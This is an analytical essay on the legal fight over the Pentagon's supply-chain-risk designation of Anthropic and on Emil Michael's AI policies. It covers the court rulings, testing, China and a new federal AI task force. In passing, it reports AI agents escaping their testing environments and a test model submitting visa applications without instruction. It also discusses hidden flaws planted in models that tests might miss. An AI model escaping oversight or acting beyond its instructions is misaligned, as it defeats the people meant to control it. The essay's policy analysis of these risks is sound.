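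It is less clear how far the argument applies to the Pentagon's version. When Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026, it said the document was for its general-access models. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the government cited repeatedly, came from a commercial model, not Claude Gov. The argument would also apply to other suppliers, since every developer decides in training what its model will and will not do. The government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. It offered no evidence that the Pentagon's tests would miss a flaw planted by Anthropic. Tests only sample a model's behaviour, so they cannot rule out a planted flaw in any model, whether it comes from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

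Michael next cited a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the Venezuela raid. He wrote that it raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic had no way to do that to a model already in use. In the same memo, Michael described the use of Claude in the operation as "clearly permitted" by the contractor's terms. Lin saw the episode as a question of unknown content that led to nothing, whereas the appeals court described a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform.

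Finally, Michael accused Anthropic of exploiting the talks for "public relations" and of acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Both sides had taken the dispute to the press. In his declaration of 17 March, Michael also cited an internal memo in which Amodei attacked OpenAI and the Pentagon. The article that revealed Amodei's memo is dated 4 March, the day after the determination, so the memo is unlikely to have influenced Hegseth's decision. The complaint about the press did the Pentagon more legal harm than anything else in Michael's memo, because the First Amendment protects criticism of the government and Michael had listed that criticism as a reason for the designation.

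### Lin's ruling of 27 August

On 26 March, Lin suspended the section 3252 designation and both February orders. Five months later, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found first that the government had punished the company for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions, and Lin thought the officials' words proved it. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael had complained in his memo that the company "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon.

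The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept its refusal private. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, the private emails were respectful, and Hegseth first threatened the designation after the quarrel became public. She also relied on Michael's "very close" email of 4 March, which suggested to her that the Pentagon was willing to settle quietly with a company it had just punished in public. A new contract would not have removed the danger of secret sabotage that the government was by then describing in court, though a more charitable reading of the email is that Michael hoped a contract would remove the supply-chain risk.

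Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacking, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by stubbornly insisting on its terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. He explained that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for AI supply-chain assessments. He knew the subject, but the only analysis supporting the designation came from the official who was negotiating with the company at the time.

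Lin also thought the stated reasons were a pretext. Michael had produced the factual basis for the decision one working day after Hegseth announced it, and the justification changed during the case. The government had also kept working with Anthropic despite portraying it as a saboteur. From April, officials discussed with the company how to use its new model, Mythos, which it was offering for cyber defence, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

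Anthropic had learned the factual basis for the designation only by suing, and Lin held that this violated its right to due process. With advance notice, Anthropic could have corrected Michael's misunderstanding of its technology before Hegseth decided. Lin cited an August 2026 decision in which the D.C. Circuit itself required such notice for Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company.

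The government no longer defended Hegseth's order to contractors and conceded that no statute supported it. *ICYMI: Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that the Justice Department described a narrower designation. It did not stop contractors from using Claude for work outside the Pentagon or, under a general licence, from using it to write software for a national security system. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the measures, if fully enforced, would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

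Lin left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and choose another supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the Pentagon in the appeals case, thought she had gone too far. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agreed that the words "national security" should not end judicial review, but objected that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". That uncertainty is real and would justify refusing to buy Claude, but it does not show that Anthropic was an adversary, as section 3252 requires.

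### The appeals court's ruling of 25 September

The 2018 act does not contain that requirement. The D.C. Circuit had already declined in April to suspend the designation under that act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against court management of military procurement during an active conflict. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Judge Karen Henderson said at the hearing in May that she saw no evidence of malice "despite the best efforts" of Michael. Her two colleagues eventually decided that the Pentagon did not need evidence of malice.

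Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the statute's definition of supply-chain risk to include the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to "deny" its function. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and Claude had declined some requests from government users. The majority concluded that this met the definition. The judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but they held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why".

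Anthropic answered that it has no "kill switch", which is true of installed models. Katsas replied that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". The Pentagon will need new versions, and Anthropic will have shaped each of them. This is the part of Michael's case that survived, and it does not depend on his claims about backdoors or bad faith. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude.

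The judges treated the lack of advance notice as harmless. Anthropic (2026) says in its brief that it received the determination on 19 March, more than two weeks after Hegseth signed it. Anthropic then responded, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider. The majority reasoned that because he had rejected the company's arguments afterwards, it could not show that hearing them earlier would have helped. This reasoning is open to doubt, because by June Hegseth was defending a decision he had publicly called final.

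On free speech, the majority drew the opposite conclusion from Lin about the same events. Katsas wrote that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025, kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay, and acted only when the company rejected a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the passage. The chronology cannot settle the matter, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a public criticism and a refusal of the Pentagon's terms. Michael's memo is harder to reconcile with the majority's view, because he counted Anthropic's conduct in the press as a reason in itself for the designation.

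Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute and did not decide the speech question. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the terms that precede it in the act, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She read the act as covering subversive and deceptive conduct but not "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also faults the majority for relying on a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

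The majority has a good textual argument, since Congress wrote "adversary" in one law and "any person" in the other. But its reading has no obvious limit. Under it, any company that trains a model to refuse something, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms, "manipulates" the model's function. The main protection left to AI companies is the requirement to consider less intrusive measures, which the court let Hegseth satisfy without a detailed inquiry.

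The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, is worried about this breadth. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the outcome "troubling" and warns of greater uncertainty for contractors. CCIA had joined TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) supporting Anthropic, and technology companies have a commercial interest in limiting the Pentagon's power to exclude them, but CCIA's concern matches Henderson's.

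### How both rulings can stand

The courts reviewed separate designations. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252, but it said they did not control a case under the 2018 act. Congress assigned cases under that act to the D.C. Circuit alone. Lin's ruling also covers Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors, neither of which was before the appeals court. So the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of subcontracts for its work, but the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott remain unlawful.

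The courts disagreed about speech partly because they used different legal tests, not because they applied different statutes. Lin made the government prove that it would have acted anyway, while the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. The rest of the disagreement is about Hegseth's and Michael's motives, and a higher court may have to resolve it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, and the exclusion stays in force until the court acts. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,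 expects the full court to rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Replacing Claude

In May 2026, the month of the appeals hearing, the Pentagon signed agreements with other AI suppliers without waiting for the courts. Michael promised that the department would "never again" depend on a single supplier. Lin's orders did not prevent the agreements, and the designation under the 2018 act was in force throughout.

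The 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products passed at the beginning of September. If Michael's figure of 90 per cent for that month is right, about a tenth of the classified AI work was still on Claude around then. The rest had moved in about six months, which supports Lin's view that ordinary purchasing decisions could have dealt with much of the problem.

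## Michael on China, AI risk and government power over AI companies

Michael justifies the pace of his AI programme mainly by pointing to competition with China. At his 2025 Senate hearing, he cited China's progress as a reason to move quickly. When GenAI.mil opened that December, he said in the CDAO's announcement that there was "no prize for second place" in the race for AI dominance.

### The argument for speed

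Michael thinks China's political system gives it an advantage. He said in December 2025 that when the Chinese make something a national priority, "they can dictate top down", which "could cause a lot of action" (GovCIO Media's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict With China*). American officials have to negotiate a contract to get a company's model, as Michael found with Anthropic.

Michael has offered little public evidence about what China's military has built, but independent researchers support part of his account. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes a drive led by Xi Jinping to bring universities, laboratories and commercial suppliers into military work. Chinese military writers call the goal "intelligentization", meaning faster decisions and strikes. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and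 Emerging Technology (CSET) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), CSET's summary of an article by three of its experts, describes a rapid push to build AI into China's forces. The requests are good evidence of what China wants but weaker evidence of what it has, since an army usually asks for things it lacks.

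Michael has been less specific about the risks of delay. In May 2026 he told a Senate subcommittee that his mandate was to deliver technology "at velocity and scale", according to the War Department, and he warned against losing technological dominance. Hegseth explicitly compared the risks in his January 2026 AI strategy, declaring that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. The article adds that a three-month lead in model performance can vanish if the other side is better at using AI in operations. FPRI likewise sees the competition as more about adoption than invention.

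That is a good argument for using AI widely, but it does not show how much testing the Pentagon can safely skip. Michael's most vivid example, the hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond, is about the speed of a weapon in battle. An interceptor that had spent another six months in testing would react just as fast. The delay would matter if China attacked during those six months, and Michael has not said how likely he thinks that is.

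In September 2026 a Pentagon official rejected calls to slow AI development, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". The speaker was probably Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, not Michael. Graham attributes the remark to the Pentagon's "top AI officer", while reporters usually call Michael the chief technology officer. The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026) had described Stanley two weeks earlier as the department's most senior AI official, and Harper reports that Stanley spoke at a defence conference that same week. Stanley works under Michael, who may well agree. The objection applies only to a proposal that America slow down alone, since a slowdown that China also accepted would not be unilateral.

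### Fast adoption and missing tests

In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) accept much of the case for speed. They agree that many of the rules the Pentagon removed should have gone long ago, and that a military gains more from using a technology broadly than from fielding it first. But they object that the Pentagon has removed old requirements without building the capacity to evaluate what it now deploys.

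Under Hegseth's strategy, a Barrier Removal Board can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not imposed by statute. The strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI suppliers on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon did not add evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity to match. In June, Trump signed a national security memorandum that repeated the deadline for adopting models. One of its four pillars was assurance, the work of ensuring that AI is reliable and controllable, but it assigned no office or money to that work. The Pentagon then missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

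The war with Iran shows how much may depend on such testing. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Their account is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement in June that people still draw up target lists "independent of AI". He may have meant lists that planners prepare long before a war, or that a person approves every target. Even then, how closely people could check each target would depend on how many of them shared the work.

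Kane and Chaudhry's evidence on reliability is less persuasive. They cite an April 2025 benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the benchmark measured recall from training, which is a different task from reading a military database. But their main point holds without those numbers. A model can be reliable at one task and poor at another, and people tend to defer to a fluent recommendation that comes with exact coordinates. Only tests on the military task can show where that deference is safe. Kane and Chaudhry add that troops will stop using a system if they do not know how it fails, so hurried testing may also slow adoption.

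The Government Accountability Office found that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The office had had that job since 2022, and Michael had been running the Pentagon's AI work for six months. The vacancies do not prove that any system failed, and the Pentagon may have hired since, but it has also taken on most of its new suppliers since then. In October, senators from both parties proposed a bill that would make the secretary of defense set new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

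Michael does not appear to have answered Kane and Chaudhry directly. He has replied in general terms that there is "risk in everything" and that he wants guardrails suited to military use, without saying who will do the testing. He could defend the 30-day rule by arguing that new models usually make fewer mistakes than old ones, so a year of testing would mean a year of worse answers. This argument is convincing for office work but much less so for targeting. In his case against Anthropic, Michael warned that the company might hide a flaw in its next model. If a supplier could do that, 30 days is not long to find the flaw, and the same problem would arise with all eight suppliers.

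### The dangers he accepts and the one he has not addressed

Michael acknowledges that AI can be dangerous. At a Washington Post event on 4 June 2026, he said he was concerned about the "cyber weapons" that companies were releasing, such as Anthropic's Mythos. He said the companies had a responsibility "to be careful and thoughtful about what they're doing" (Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). By then, the Pentagon had spent about two months discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos. His concern was compatible with the Pentagon's interest, since a model that finds weaknesses in software can help defenders as well as attackers. Both show that Michael took the model's abilities seriously.

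At his 2025 hearing, he also acknowledged the danger that China will steal American technology. He warned that Anthropic, as a supplier, might withdraw or alter its product. In each of these cases the danger comes from people, whether hackers, spies or company executives.

In September, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, wrote that AI insiders believed the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts drew more than 150 million views. He said OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that is far more capable than people and can improve itself. He said such systems would be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources".

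Michael replied on 10 September at a defence industry conference in Washington. He said it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" of predictions that AI would put 40 per cent of Americans out of work or destroy humanity. He said this led to "fear of data centers, fear of change", all in "one well-written tweet". According to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), he said the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with the government could reduce the potential harms.

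The phrase "doom loop" describes how fears spread without showing that any of them is mistaken, and Michael grouped several very different fears together. Someone could think the unemployment forecast absurd and still want to know what would stop an AI system pursuing its own ends. He mentioned the fear of a "dystopian" world of unstoppable AI, but in the reported passages he gave no reason to think it unfounded. Part of Coxon's warning also resembles Michael's, since a system that can "hack anything" would be a more powerful version of the cyber weapons that worried Michael in June.

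The market is the weakest of his three remedies for this particular danger. Coxon's complaint was that competition between companies was making them reckless, and more competition would not obviously help with that. A company that slows down to test its model may lose business to one that does not. Customers can leave a company whose product leaks their data or fails them, but a disaster would mostly harm people who were not customers of either company. His other two remedies, industry cooperation and government involvement, are more relevant because they could change those incentives, though they would need to include some way to restrain a company that wanted to go faster.

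In Michael's defence, the beliefs of AI insiders do not establish that extinction is likely, and an official may reasonably decline to base policy on a viral post. But there is evidence for the more modest claim that developers do not always control their systems. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research non-profit, over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. An Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, which became the first case for the White House task force that Michael helps to lead. These incidents are far less serious than extinction, but better protection against spies would not have prevented them if the models acted without anyone's instruction. Michael has said little in public about this kind of loss of control, though his official duties now require him to deal with it.

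### The Super Intelligence Force

At the beginning of October 2026, Trump named Michael as one of four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. The administration has told its agencies to call all AI "super intelligence." Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Michael is a vice chair, along with Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has no statutory authority or budget. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its leaders still have the powers of their own offices. The FTC, for instance, is investigating two of the companies the task force is supposed to coordinate with.

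The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The first covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and the second covers biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses. The third is "model control and accountability", which appears to include the danger Michael left out in September.

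The administration is divided over how much to oversee AI companies. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) places Michael with David Sacks among the officials who worry that a slowdown or new regulation would reduce competition between frontier companies. Wiles and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, have encouraged some oversight, including voluntary government reviews of new models. So in this job Michael answers to someone who has favoured more scrutiny than he has. The vice president has said that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), and the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

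### A protocol for reporting breaches

Michael's assignment is to build the system through which AI companies report trouble to the government. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the system should give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. In the week of the first meeting, the four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

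The idea is sound, because a weakness in one company's model may exist in others, and a government that hears early can warn the other companies. But users try to jailbreak popular models all the time, so a duty to report every attempt would make serious cases hard to spot. A duty to report only serious harm could mean the warning comes too late. A useful protocol would also have to cover a model that misbehaves without any attacker, as in the visa case, and set a deadline for telling the government.

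Companies must also trust the people who receive the reports. Anthropic has reason to be cautious, since Michael's memo used the company's dealings with the press against it. An Anthropic engineer who finds a flaw in Claude might fear that the Pentagon would cite the report in its next court filing. The protocol could reduce that fear by limiting what officials may do with the information, or by sending reports to an office that isn't in a contract dispute. But Michael's office has the technical staff for the task and shares the military's interest in secure models, so choosing him makes some sense.

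No protocol appears to have been published by 6 December 2026. By then the task force had agreed deadlines for other measures, at a meeting Michael attended, with the six companies that signed a White House accord on AI safety in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a review by an independent committee of its board. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the five dated commitments concerns reporting breaches to the government.

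### Export controls and trust in markets

In October, Michael vowed to use a range of executive powers, including export controls, to check the behaviour of AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain technology abroad. The president would not need a new law from Congress to impose a licence requirement, which could cost frontier AI companies a great deal of revenue because they have customers all over the world.

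Michael could not do this alone, because the Commerce Department administers most export controls on commercial technology. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, was on better terms with Anthropic in September, when he called the company's quarrel with the administration a "kerfuffle" that was over. Michael replied that he was glad Anthropic had "fixed their issues with the rest of the government", but that the Pentagon's needs had not changed.

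The threat can be reconciled with his trust in markets. Few supporters of free markets think a company should be able to sell a weapon to anyone, and in June Michael had described some models as cyber weapons. On this view, companies should decide what to build and how fast, while the government controls what reaches hostile countries. In September he had also named both the market and engagement with the government as remedies. Holding the threat in reserve might also spare companies the detailed regulation that he thinks would reduce competition.

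But he tied the threat to cooperation, which is harder to reconcile with a free market. Companies can't plan for a demand to cooperate if officials decide afterwards what cooperation required, as they could for a published rule requiring export licences for models with certain abilities. A commitment is also less voluntary when a company may lose its foreign customers by refusing. Buyers abroad who lose access to American models may turn to Chinese ones, which would hurt America in a competition Michael wants it to win.

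Michael argues that Anthropic should not add rules of its own to the law. By the same principle, an official should not punish a company for declining to do something that no law or regulation requires. Michael could reply that Congress passed the export-control laws and gave the executive wide discretion under them. That would be a good answer if he restricted a model's export because of what it could do in an enemy's hands, but a poor one if he restricted one company's model and left an equally capable rival's alone because the rival had been more helpful.
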